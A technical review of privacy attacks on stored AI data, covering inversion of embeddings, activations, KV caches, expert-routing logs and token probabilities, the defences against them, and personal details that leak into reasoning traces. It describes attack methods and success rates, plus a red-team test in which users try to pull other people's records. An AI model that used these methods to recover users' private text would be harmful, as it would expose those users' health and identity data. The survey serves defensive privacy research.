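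These tests made the thief's task easier by drawing the training texts for both encoders from the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers, even when the target was a medical record. A thief with only medical embeddings would have to train on those and guess which public texts resembled them.

Vec2vec is also slow and unstable to train. *Mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaces its neural networks with a single matrix that is close to a rotation. It groups each set of embeddings into 20 clusters and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another. It uses these matches to pair each embedding with the average of its likely neighbours in the other space, fits a rotation to the pairs, and repeats the pairing and fitting until the result settles. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor and used 60,000 texts, compared with one to seven days on a graphics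 processor and two million texts for vec2vec. The correct counterpart was the closest embedding at least 96% of the time. Dar tested only the alignment of the two spaces and did not try to recover text, but the method reduces the time and data needed for the first step of such an attack.

### Finding out which encoder made the embeddings

Vec2text and Zero2Text both need to run the victim's encoder, so the attacker has to know which one it is. Hiding the encoder's name offers little protection. The length of a stolen embedding rules out many candidates, and *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) identified encoders without seeing any embeddings.

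One attack identifies the encoder behind a search system that returns documents from a public collection. The attacker builds copies of the system with different encoders, sends the same query to the original and every copy, and eliminates each encoder whose copy returns a different set of documents from the original. In a test with 13 open encoders and three returned documents, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions each identified the right encoder on their own. All 11 random-character strings tested also worked. The method requires the right encoder to be among the candidates, and the experiments did not include commercial encoders.

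A search system can make its encoder harder to identify by returning only documents whose similarity to the query exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, only 8 of the questions still identified the encoder. Depending on the encoder, the threshold can also make the search miss relevant documents. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small encoder, the share of relevant documents found fell from 97% to 39%. For e5-large-v2, the share did not change, but only because almost every document passed the threshold.

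Raelijohn and colleagues also compare what existing inversion attacks require. They list ALGEN as needing only leaked embeddings, but its formula also needs the matching texts. They state that every attack needs either the encoder or some text-embedding pairs, but they omit vec2vec, which needs neither. The table corrects both points.

| Attack | Queries to the victim's encoder | Known pairs from the victim | What it recovers |
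|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Millions for training, then more for each text | None | Exact short texts |
| Transfer attack | None | Up to 8,000 | Some of the wording |
| ALGEN | None | 1 to 1,000 | Some of the wording and names |
| Zero2Text | About 2,180 for each text | None | Some of the wording and names |
| Vec2vec | None | None, but tens of thousands of embeddings | Topics, diagnoses and fragments |

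### Why the attacker must know about the defence

Most defences change the embeddings before the company stores them. An attack trained on unchanged embeddings will usually do badly on the changed ones, even if the change removes no information.

In a simple example, shuffling, the company rearranges the numbers in every embedding in the same secret order. Search works exactly as before because the similarities between embeddings stay the same. A ready-made copy of vec2text would probably produce nonsense because every number would be in the wrong place, but the shuffled embeddings still contain all the original information. ALGEN gets around the shuffling by fitting its matrix to the shuffled pairs. When Chen and colleagues tested this on text-embedding-ada-002, Rouge-L fell only from 38 to 34.

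A secret rotation of the whole space would have the same weakness, and the attacker might not need pairs to undo it, since mini-vec2vec is designed to find rotations without them. A defence tested only against attackers who don't know about it may fail against one who does. A useful test lets the attacker know the method and train on protected embeddings, because leaked code or former employees could reveal the method.

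### Random noise

The most common defence is to add a small random amount to every number in the embedding, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In an embedding of 768 numbers, noise with σ = 0.01 moves the embedding by about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, while a typical embedding has length 1. Researchers often choose σ = 0.01 because in earlier tests it badly disrupted vec2text but barely affected search.

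In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who expects it. The attacker sees only noisy embeddings, including those of any texts they submit. If σ is secret, the attacker can estimate it, typically with an error of less than 1%, by submitting the same text ten times and measuring how much the embeddings vary.

They explain that vec2text fails because its corrector relies on the difference between the stolen embedding and the embedding of the current guess, and both now contain noise. The difference therefore contains noise of about 0.39 instead of 0.28. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise doesn't, so the corrector ends up trying to correct the noise.

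Their solution is to remove some of the noise before inversion. Normally, one would train a denoising network on noisy embeddings paired with clean ones, but this attacker has no clean ones. Wang and colleagues instead used a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which measures a denoiser's average error from noisy data alone. For a noisy embedding y of d numbers and a denoiser h, the estimate is

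‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

The first term measures how much the denoiser changes its input. The divergence, div h(y), measures how strongly each output number responds to a small change in the matching input number, so it is high for a denoiser that lets the noise through. If a denoiser returns its input unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is d, so the estimate is dσ², the average squared error of a noisy embedding. The aim of training is to find a denoiser with a lower estimate.

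For the full attack, DAEI, Wang and colleagues first trained the denoiser, then trained a first-guess model on denoised embeddings. They then trained the two together so that the denoiser would preserve details that matter for the wording. Finally, they trained a corrector that receives denoised versions of the stolen embedding and the embedding of the guess. They used up to seven million texts from search and question-answering collections, and limited the test texts to 32 tokens. They attacked two open encoders, GTR-base and GTE-base, with σ = 0.01.

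| Attack | GTR-base, BLEU | GTR-base, F1 | GTE-base, BLEU | GTE-base, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text, no noise | 63 | 87 | 44 | 76 |
| Vec2text trained on clean embeddings | 13 | 50 | 8 | 32 |
| Vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 19 | 58 | 12 | 40 |
| Denoiser without joint training | 36 | 72 | 27 | 59 |
| DAEI | 49 | 77 | 32 | 63 |

All rows except the first are attacks on noisy embeddings. Noise is a strong defence against the attack in the second row, cutting the BLEU score on GTR-base from 63 to 13, but DAEI raises the score to 49. The denoiser doesn't have to be very good for this to work. Before joint training, it removed only 29% of the squared error on GTR-base and 24% on GTE-base.

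Using a different noise level for each embedding would give a company little protection within the range Wang and colleagues tested. They trained DAEI on GTR-base with σ = 0.01 and tested it at seven levels without retraining. BLEU was 49 at σ = 0.005, 0.008 and 0.01, then 48 at 0.012, 46 at 0.015, 44 at 0.018 and 40 at 0.02.

DAEI also worked on several kinds of text it had not seen in training. On medical exam questions, it scored 49, compared with 17 for vec2text trained on noisy embeddings and 67 for vec2text without noise. On toxic prompts, the scores were 72, 21 and 81 respectively. DAEI also beat the noise-trained vec2text on Python programming tasks (51 to 19) and claims about climate (35 to 14). It scored only 8 on news articles, but even vec2text without noise scored only 10.

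The study underestimates a realistic attacker in one respect. If the pharmacy buys embeddings from OpenAI and adds the noise itself, an attacker can buy clean embeddings of other texts, add similar noise, and train a denoiser on the pairs. Training on pairs should be easier than learning from noisy embeddings alone.

Noise still offers some protection. On both encoders, DAEI recovered less from noisy embeddings than vec2text did from clean ones, and a thief with only ready-made software would recover far less. Wang and colleagues do not report exact matches, so the share of complete sentences that noise still protects is unknown. They also did not test σ above 0.02 or measure search quality themselves.

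More noise protects embeddings better but soon makes them less useful. Chen and colleagues tested this with the ALGEN attack on text-embedding-ada-002. They also trained a classifier on the noisy embeddings to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A noise level of 0.01 lowered Rouge-L from 38 to 36 and the classifier's accuracy from 74.5% to 67%. At 0.05, Rouge-L fell to 21, but accuracy fell to 49.5%, not far above the 40.5% they got with random vectors. Each embedding has 1,536 numbers, so the noise vector at that level is about twice as long as the embedding. Search may tolerate noise better or worse than this task.

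### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also adds noise, but it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The version used for embeddings requires that, for any two embeddings e and e′ and any possible output o,

Pr[M(e) = o] ≤ exp(ε × dist(e, e′)) × Pr[M(e′) = o]

M is the procedure that adds the noise, dist is the distance between the two embeddings, and ε is the privacy budget. A smaller ε requires more noise. Because the limit loosens with distance, the noise makes texts with similar embeddings harder to tell apart than unrelated texts, so it tends to hide wording before topic.

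Chen and colleagues tested differential privacy against ALGEN with privacy budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 12. Rouge-L fell to between 11 and 13 on every encoder. Random vectors scored 12 on the same test, so these scores are no evidence that ALGEN recovered anything. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of the defences they tried is adequate, noting that the attack kept more than a quarter of its original score. By their own figures, differential privacy stopped this attack, and at a budget of 12, classifiers still worked almost as well as on unprotected embeddings.

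The result might not hold against an attacker with more data. ALGEN had at most 1,000 pairs, while one classifier learned from 540,000 protected examples. If a classifier can extract a category from protected embeddings, a thief with enough labelled examples can too. For example, if the embeddings can still be used to find messages about psychiatric medicines, the thief can use them to find the people who sent those messages.

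Kim and colleagues tested Zero2Text against differential privacy on biomedical texts embedded with text-embedding-3-small. They express the privacy budget per number in the embedding. The results below are for Laplace noise, and a second type of noise gave nearly the same scores.

| Budget per number | Rouge-L |
|---|---|
| No protection | 26 |
| 4 | 25 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 1 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 14 |

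Kim and colleagues conclude that the defence is not enough. That is clearly right for the weaker settings, but the strictest setting nearly halved the score. That setting amounts to a total budget of 384 for an embedding of 1,536 numbers, far looser than the budgets of 1 to 12 in the ALGEN study, although the two papers may not scale their embeddings in the same way. Kim and colleagues did not measure how well search worked at any of these settings, so it is still unknown whether some budget both stops Zero2Text and leaves a usable index.

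### Rounding and trained transformations

Quantization stores each number with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Many companies already do this because it cuts storage to a quarter. Seputis and colleagues tested two 8-bit methods and found that both reduced what vec2text could recover while preserving search quality. They recommend quantization over noise because it is simpler and more widely applicable.

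However, Seputis and colleagues used ready-made attack models trained on full-precision embeddings, so the attacker was unaware of the defence. A quantized embedding of 768 numbers at 8 bits each still has 6,144 bits, about 13 times the maximum that 32 tokens need, so lack of space can't explain why the attack did worse. An attacker could round the training embeddings in the same way and retrain vec2text on them. The study did not test this, so quantization's protection is unproven, though it is worth having for its storage savings.

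A company can also train a network to remove the sensitive information. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, Eguard, which converts each embedding into a new one of the same length. The network is trained to reduce the mutual information between the new embedding and the text, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Training also penalises the network when the new embedding does worse on the tasks the company needs. Since text consists of separate words and embeddings consist of continuous numbers, Liu and colleagues estimate the mutual information with another network that first turns the text into numbers.

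The Eguard paper reports that the defence protected over 95% of tokens from inversion, and that results on four tasks were over 98% consistent with those from the original embeddings. It also reports that the defence held up against an attacker who has the protection network and trains on its output, which is a more demanding test than using only ready-made attacks. However, the studies of the newer attacks ALGEN, Zero2Text and DAEI did not include Eguard, so its protection against them is untested. The average can also hide a serious leak, because 5% of a 20-token message is one token, which could reveal a diagnosis such as "bipolar".

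### Encryption and access control

Encryption protects the index without reducing search quality, because the software decrypts the original embeddings before each comparison. A thief who copies an encrypted disk or backup without the key can't run any of these attacks, and destroying the key is also a way to delete the data. Encryption does not protect against someone who controls the running server. Embeddings can be compared while still encrypted, but this takes much more computation.

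Access control limits who can read the embeddings. The pharmacy's search software needs to return leaflets, not their embeddings, and few employees need to export the whole index. Storing customers' messages in a separate index from the leaflets would also give a thief fewer known pairs.

Limiting queries is harder. The pharmacy can restrict how often people use its chatbot, but if it uses a commercial encoder, an attacker can open an account with the same provider and query the encoder directly. A private encoder that only the pharmacy can run would rule out vec2text and Zero2Text. An attacker who stole the index could then use ALGEN only if they knew some of the texts, and vec2vec only if the index was large enough.

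## Do stored activations and caches contain the prompt?

Unlike embeddings, activations and KV caches hold separate numbers for each token, which makes the text much easier to recover. Researchers have reconstructed prompts word for word, without any training, from one layer's activations and the weights of the model that computed them. KV caches reveal nearly as much, and even a list of which parts of a model were active can reveal most of a prompt's words.

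### Why different prompts have different activations

In most language models, the activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last activation can reflect the entire prompt. Several steps of the calculation lose information. For example, normalisation rescales vectors, so two that differ only in length come out the same. This is a reason to expect some collisions, where different prompts end in the same activation.

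Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. Let r(s; θ) be the last activation for prompt s in a model with weights θ, and let θ_T be the weights after T steps of training. For any two prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length,

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

with probability one over the random weights that training starts from. A function that always gives different outputs for different inputs is called injective.

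The proof is about which weights would make two given prompts collide. Suppose a model had only two weights, a and b, and its last activation was the single number a² for one prompt and b for the other. The prompts would collide only where b = a², which is a curve in the plane of possible weights. A curve has zero area, or measure zero, so a point picked at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on it.

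The same reasoning works for billions of weights because the activations are analytic (very smooth) functions of the weights. The difference between two analytic functions is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different activations. In that setting, the last position depends almost entirely on the first token where the prompts differ. The number of possible prompt pairs is finite, so the weights that give at least one pair identical activations still form a set of measure zero, and random starting weights avoid it.

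Training changes the weights, but the probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of steps. This follows from a result by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it into a set of measure zero.

Real training doesn't fully meet these conditions. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extended the result to every layer but noted that the argument does not cover clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common. The theorem also allows two activations to differ by less than a computer can store. Developers could deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Only tests can show whether real models have collisions.

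Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code. In six models and model families, they compared the last activations for every pair of prompts, which took about five billion comparisons per model. They counted two activations as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last.

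For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. None of the 343 billion resulting pairs collided. These pairs cover only a tiny sample of all possible prompts, but they were the ones most likely to collide.

Rounding can create collisions, depending on which numbers the operator rounds. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored the weights at 4 or 8 bits. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models, and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. The second test is more relevant to stored records, because an operator saving disk space would round the activations. But a collision hides only the prompts involved in it, so a small number of collisions would protect very few users.

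### Recovering a prompt token by token

SIPIT, the algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues built on their theorem, recovers the prompt from the activations at every position. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the attacker can run the model on each token in the vocabulary and see which one produces a matching activation. Once the attacker knows the first token, they can find the second the same way, and so on to the end of the prompt.

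In this invented example, the vocabulary has three words and each activation has two numbers. Each of the three middle columns gives the activation the model produces when that column's word follows the words already recovered.

| Position | Stored activation | "I" | "take" | "lithium" | Recovered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.3) | (0.8, 0.6) | I |
| 2 | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.4) | I take |
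| 3 | (0.1, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.5) | I take lithium |

The search takes at most 3 × 3 = 9 trials, compared with 3³ = 27 possible three-word prompts. The advantage grows quickly with prompt length. For a 20-token question and a vocabulary of 128,000, SIPIT needs at most 2.56 million trials, while there are about 10¹⁰² possible prompts.

SIPIT finds the right token even if the match is inexact, as long as the error in the stored activation is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. At the third position, the closest candidates are "I" and "take", which are √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 apart, so SIPIT finds the right token with any error below 0.14.

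SIPIT decides which tokens to try first by using the model's gradients, which show how the activation would respond to a change in the input. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. It recovered every token, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 65 minutes when they tried tokens in random order. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so knowledge of English could not have helped to recover them.

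SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It took an average of 112 seconds on Mistral and 549 seconds on Llama, and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Using activations from a deeper layer made recovery only slightly slower.

To run SIPIT, an attacker needs the activations at every position and the weights of the same model. A company's own engineers can run it on the company's model, but a thief who steals only the activations can't unless the model's weights are public.

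*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) tested a different search on GPT-2 Small. SIPIT checks a real token at every step, whereas this method adjusts an artificial input vector until the model's activation matches the stored one, then tests the nearest real tokens. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts with up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token, and 97.5% when those limits were raised to 2,000 and 10,000.

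The second setting can test a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, which has only about 50,000 tokens, so brute force may explain part of the improvement. The method is also slower than SIPIT, which recovered all of the same 100 prompts at 0.65 seconds per token. The more accurate of the two settings took 30.6 seconds.

Słowikowski and Majewski found that most of the words their method got wrong were common function words, while it recovered nearly all content words. An imperfect reconstruction of the pharmacy customer's question would therefore probably still include "lithium". The attacker can also detect a mistake without seeing the original prompt, because a wrong token produces an activation that doesn't match the stored one. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten billion times larger for failed reconstructions than for correct ones.

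### When only the last activation remains

An operator might save only the last token's activation for each prompt instead of one per token. The theorem still applies, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to find the prompt from that activation alone. SIPIT recovers tokens one at a time, and it would have no stored activations to compare the earlier tokens with.

*Rep2Text* provides the best evidence of what an attacker could recover. It trains a small network on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and their activations to convert the last activation into input for another language model. On 16-token passages, the method recovered roughly half of the words. Its single-word overlap score, out of 100, ranged from 46 for Llama-3.2-3B to 64 for Gemma-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score fell from about 60 on 8-token passages to 36 on 64-token ones.

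The study also included a control that the 2026 tests of commercial encoders lacked. When the researchers trained the system on activations paired with unrelated texts, its performance collapsed, so most of the recovered words must have come from the activations and not from the model's knowledge of English.

On short patient summaries, a kind of text it had not seen in training, *Rep2Text* scored 34 and 37 for the two models tested. Its reconstructions often kept the general clinical picture but included made-up details, such as an implausible body mass index. A reader might learn that a message was about a psychiatric condition, but couldn't rely on the name of the drug.

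### The KV cache

The keys and values in a KV cache are activations multiplied by fixed matrices, so they carry much of the same information. They are also a more realistic target, because services routinely store them, for up to 24 hours in OpenAI's case.

In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) attacked the caches of seven open models with one to eight billion weights, using 1,000 samples from real chatbot conversations. They assumed that the attacker, such as the company that runs the servers, can read the cache and has the weights of the model or a related one.

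The simplest attack reverses the multiplication. If x is the vector that enters a layer, the value vector is v = xW, so x = vW⁻¹ whenever the matrix W has an inverse. In the first layer, x represents a single token, which the attacker can look up. This attack recovered nearly everything from the first layer of the older Llama-7B and of Llama-3.2-1B. It failed on the other newer models, whose matrices produce a vector with fewer entries and so have no exact inverse. It also failed on deeper layers, where x mixes information from several tokens.

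The second attack, called the collision attack, works much like SIPIT. The attacker computes cache entries for candidate tokens, starting with those to which the model assigns the highest probability, and accepts one whose entry is unusually close to the stolen one. In an improved version, the attacker can also send known texts to the service and see the resulting cache, and so learn how close a true match should be. The table gives this version's Rouge-L scores, multiplied by 100.

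| Model under attack | Attacker's weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Same model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Same model | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, its base model | 87 | 12 | 48 |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-7B | 5 | 2 | 2 |

A company that adapts an open model gains little by keeping the new weights secret. The base model's weights were enough for a score of 87 on the first layer, and an attacker who has the whole cache can choose to attack that layer. Weights from a separately trained model were useless, even though the two models, Llama-7B and Llama-2-7B, are similar in size and design.

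In the third attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model, adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content" and lets the model generate text. Excluding the mismatched Llama-2-7B test, this scored between 29 and 69, depending on the model. The attack requires the cache from every layer, but it needs no search and only one run.

Luo and colleagues also designed a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache before storing it. For a block of keys K, with one row per token, the service stores

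K′ = SP(K + A)M

S, A and M are secret matrices, and P puts the rows in a new random order for each block. The service can undo S, A and M when it needs the cache. It can leave the rows shuffled because the keys already contain the position information. In the main tests, KV-Cloak reduced every attack's score to 7 or less and barely changed the models' accuracy. It added about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, less than half a percent of the time needed to compute the cache.

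Random noise was a much worse defense. It reduced Llama-3.2-1B's score to 26% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%, but the improved collision attack still scored at least 97.

The strength of KV-Cloak depends on the block size. Luo and colleagues estimate that finding the secret matrices takes on the order of (b²d + bd²) × b! operations, where b is the number of tokens in a block and d is the length of each key. With b = 16, the size they used to test accuracy, and d = 128, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. If this estimate is right, one high-end graphics processor could do the work in about a day, so blocks of 16 look too small. With 64 tokens per block, it would take about 10⁹⁵ operations.

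Standard encryption doesn't have this problem. Luo and colleagues rejected it as too slow after measuring three seconds per gigabyte, but they used an unoptimised implementation. OpenAI encrypts the tensors it stores, so encryption must be practical in at least some systems.

Some attacks on caches don't require access to the tensors. If a service shares one cache among its users, a prompt that begins like someone else's gets a faster reply. An attacker can gradually rebuild another user's prompt by sending guesses and timing the replies, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CachePrune*. Keeping each user's cache separate prevents this, but users may wait up to 14 times longer for the first token of a reply to a 10,000-token prompt.

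Wu and colleagues' system compromises by sharing only the tokens an automatic detector hasn't marked as sensitive. If the detector misses a sensitive token, the system can share it. A detector that looks for names and account numbers, for example, might not mark a drug name such as "lithium".

### Traces of deleted text in later cache entries

Beyond the first layer, the keys and values at each position also reflect earlier tokens. Deleting the cache entries for a sentence may therefore leave traces of it in the entries for the tokens after it.

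Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) found in *KV-Repurpose* that a cache can reveal text that came before the cached part. They were building a system that caches documents for use in many different prompts. They wrote prompts that gave a surname and then a document, and cached only the part after the surname. When they reused that part in a new prompt and asked for the name, gpt-oss-120b gave the right one at least once in three attempts for 35 of 100 common surnames. No names leaked when they built the cache without one.

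The first prompt also told the model to recall the name, so the leak would probably be smaller in normal use. Still, the experiment shows that a cache can reveal text that was never in the cached portion.

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot receives the lithium question, adds a leaflet about painkillers after it, and caches the processed leaflet for other customers. The cached leaflet could carry traces of the first customer's diagnosis even after the pharmacy deletes her message. Ikeda and colleagues avoid this by processing each document separately, with no user text before it, when they build the reusable cache.

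### Which experts the model used

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. An operator might log these choices to see how evenly the work is spread across machines. The log looks harmless because it contains only the numbers identifying the chosen experts.

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for each token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so one layer's choice carries at most log₂ 35,960 ≈ 15 bits, and all 24 layers carry at most 363 bits. The router picks some combinations more often than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) estimate a tighter limit of 206 bits per token in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. Identifying one token in the model's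 vocabulary of 201,088 takes only about 18 bits.

Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model and trained a decoder to identify tokens from the resulting expert choices. A version that treated each token separately identified 63.1% of tokens in new text, while one that used the choices for a 32-token passage together identified 91.2%. The attacker needs sample texts with their expert choices from the same kind of model, but no activations from the victim.

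The 91.2% is a share of tokens, not of complete passages. If the errors were independent, only about 5% of 32-token passages would be perfect, although many more would be readable. Replacing some of the recorded choices with random ones reduced recovery but didn't eliminate it. Nuriyev and Kulp tested only one model, used the choices from all 24 layers and did not systematically test longer texts. They recommend that operators treat these logs as carefully as the text itself.

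### Next-token probabilities

At each step of a reply, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some services return a few of these probabilities to developers, and an operator might log them to measure how confident the model was.

The model gets the probabilities by multiplying its final activation h by a fixed matrix and rescaling the results to add up to one. For any two tokens i and j,

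log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the matrix rows for those tokens. Each pair of probabilities therefore gives one linear equation for the entries of h. If h has 4,096 entries, 4,096 independent equations are enough to solve for it. Someone who doesn't know the matrix can still get a version of h that differs from the original only by a fixed linear transformation. A full record of the probabilities is thus almost equivalent to a record of the final activation.

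*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used next-token probabilities to recover hidden prompts. The researchers trained a language model on two million prompts and the probabilities that followed them. With the probabilities from one step of the reply, the model exactly recovered 24% of new prompts to Llama 2 Chat. With 64 steps it recovered 51%, because some parts of a prompt don't affect the reply until later. For the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered 33% with 32 steps.

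Results on unfamiliar kinds of prompts varied widely. With 64 steps on Llama 2 Chat, the method exactly recovered 60% of requests for code but only 13% of prompts from a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm.

Replies can reveal prompts even without the probabilities. In the same comparison on Llama 2 Chat, an earlier method that used only the generated text recovered 21% of prompts exactly. A service that deletes a question but keeps the answer may therefore have kept part of the question.

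### How the records compare

The table orders the records by how much text researchers recovered from them. The order of the middle rows is approximate because the studies measured recovery differently and used texts of different lengths.

| Record | What else the attacker needs | What researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every position | The same model's weights | The whole prompt, exactly |
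| KV cache | The same or the base model's weights | Nearly the whole prompt |
| Expert selections | Sample texts with their selections | 91% of tokens in 32-token passages |
| Next-token probabilities over many steps | Sample prompts with their probabilities | 13% to 60% of prompts exactly, for Llama 2 Chat |
| Last activation only | Sample texts with their activations | About half the words in 16-token passages |

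A single probe score reveals far less than any of these. The simplest probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. For an activation with 4,096 entries, the score gives one equation with 4,096 unknowns, so a huge number of texts could have produced it. A score rounded to two decimals carries less than seven bits, which is too few to identify even one token, so it reveals little beyond what the probe detects.

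This protection weakens as the number of scores grows. The scores of 4,096 independent probes, stored at full precision, would be enough to calculate the activation. An operator can avoid this by running only a few probes while the activations are still in memory and storing only rounded scores, though this may not be enough for safety monitoring.

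## What do reasoning traces reveal about users, and does hiding them help?

A reasoning trace is already in words, so anyone who can open it can read it, while an attacker has to turn an embedding or a cache back into words first. In tests, models regularly copied personal details from the prompt into their traces, even when instructed not to and when they kept the same details out of their answers. The largest AI companies now hide full traces from users. This prevents casual reading, but the details stay in the record, and in 2026 researchers managed to read hundreds of thousands of encrypted traces that developers had put online.

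### Why models repeat personal details

When a model writes a fact in its reasoning trace, it can use that fact in later steps. To work out whether the pharmacy's customer can take ibuprofen with lithium, for example, the model has to name lithium in the trace.

Models also copy details they don't need into their traces. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) read 100 traces that contained private data and labelled how it got there. In 74.8% of the leaks, the model had restated a single fact. For example, when asked for a user's age, it wrote the age down before considering whether to share it. Green and colleagues compare this to thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. In another 16.5% of the leaks, the model restated several facts, and in 6.8% it referred to the user by name.

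Training probably contributes too. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* that developers usually train models to follow instructions in their answers but not in their traces. A model can therefore ignore a privacy rule throughout its reasoning and still obey it in the answer.

### Telling models to use placeholders

Green and colleagues built their main test from 20 invented user profiles, each with 26 facts such as name, age and health conditions. The model acted as the user's assistant in one of eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and had to decide whether to share one of the facts. Combining every profile, fact and situation gave 4,160 prompts. The right decision depended on the situation, because a doctor needs to know a patient's age and a restaurant doesn't.

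The eight reasoning models tested, all open, also had instructions to write a placeholder such as `<age>` in their traces instead of any real detail, but they almost never did. Between 19% and 78% of their traces contained at least one real fact from the profile.

The researchers then tried forcing the models to comply. They paused each model when it finished reasoning, had a second model replace every personal detail in the trace with a placeholder, and let the first model write its answer from the altered trace. The last two columns of the table show the effect in percentage points. Usefulness is the share of appropriate facts that the model shared, and answer privacy is the share of cases in which the answer disclosed nothing inappropriate.

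| Model | Traces with a placeholder | Traces with real data | Change in usefulness | Change in answer privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 0.9% | 78.0% | −3 | +10 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.1% | 54.6% | −2 | 0 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 0.2% | 53.7% | −15 | +4 |
| R1-Llama-70B | 0.4% | 52.9% | −15 | +3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.5% | 51.9% | −13 | +6 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 0.5% | 51.4% | −12 | +2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% | 49.5% | +5 | 0 |
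| s1-32B | 0.8% | 19.1% | −10 | 0 |

On average, anonymising the traces lowered usefulness by 8.13 points and raised answer privacy by 3.13 points. The drop in usefulness varied widely between models. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 lost little or no usefulness because, as a further experiment showed, they took the personal data from the prompt when the prompt and the trace differed.

A service that only needs a safer archive could avoid most of this drawback by letting the model answer from the original trace and then anonymising the copy it stores. That copy would be less useful if the model needed it later in the conversation, and the method would work only if the software detected every personal detail.

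The figures in the table are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because every prompt in this test asked about a personal fact. They also depend on how long the model reasons. In a smaller experiment, Green and colleagues forced three models to lengthen their traces from 175 to 1,050 tokens. The share of traces with private data rose by 12.35 points on average. Answer privacy improved by 9.85 points, so someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that longer reasoning made the models more private.

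### Details that appear only in the trace

A person who reviews or deletes the visible chat never sees details that appear in the trace but not in the answer. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (November 2026) measured how often details appear only in the trace. The tests simulated services such as a hospital's patient portal and a tax office. Each prompt contained invented records for three people, with fields such as birth date, social security number and diagnosis, and a rule that the logged-in user could receive only their own data. The user then tried to get someone else's.

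There were 630 such requests, in six languages. Some asked for the data directly, some gave a wrong value and asked the model to correct it, and others asked for a translation, summary or export of the records. Another 270 were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain person's diagnosis was paranoid schizophrenia. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights. The percentages leave out replies whose reasoning ran past the length limit.

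| Model | Leak only in the trace | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace, yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 49% | 0% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 23% | 74% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22% | 42% | 73% |
| Apertus 70B | 20% | 51% | No result |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% | 0% | 58% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 13% | 75% | 62% |
| Apertus 8B | 7% | 79% | 87% |
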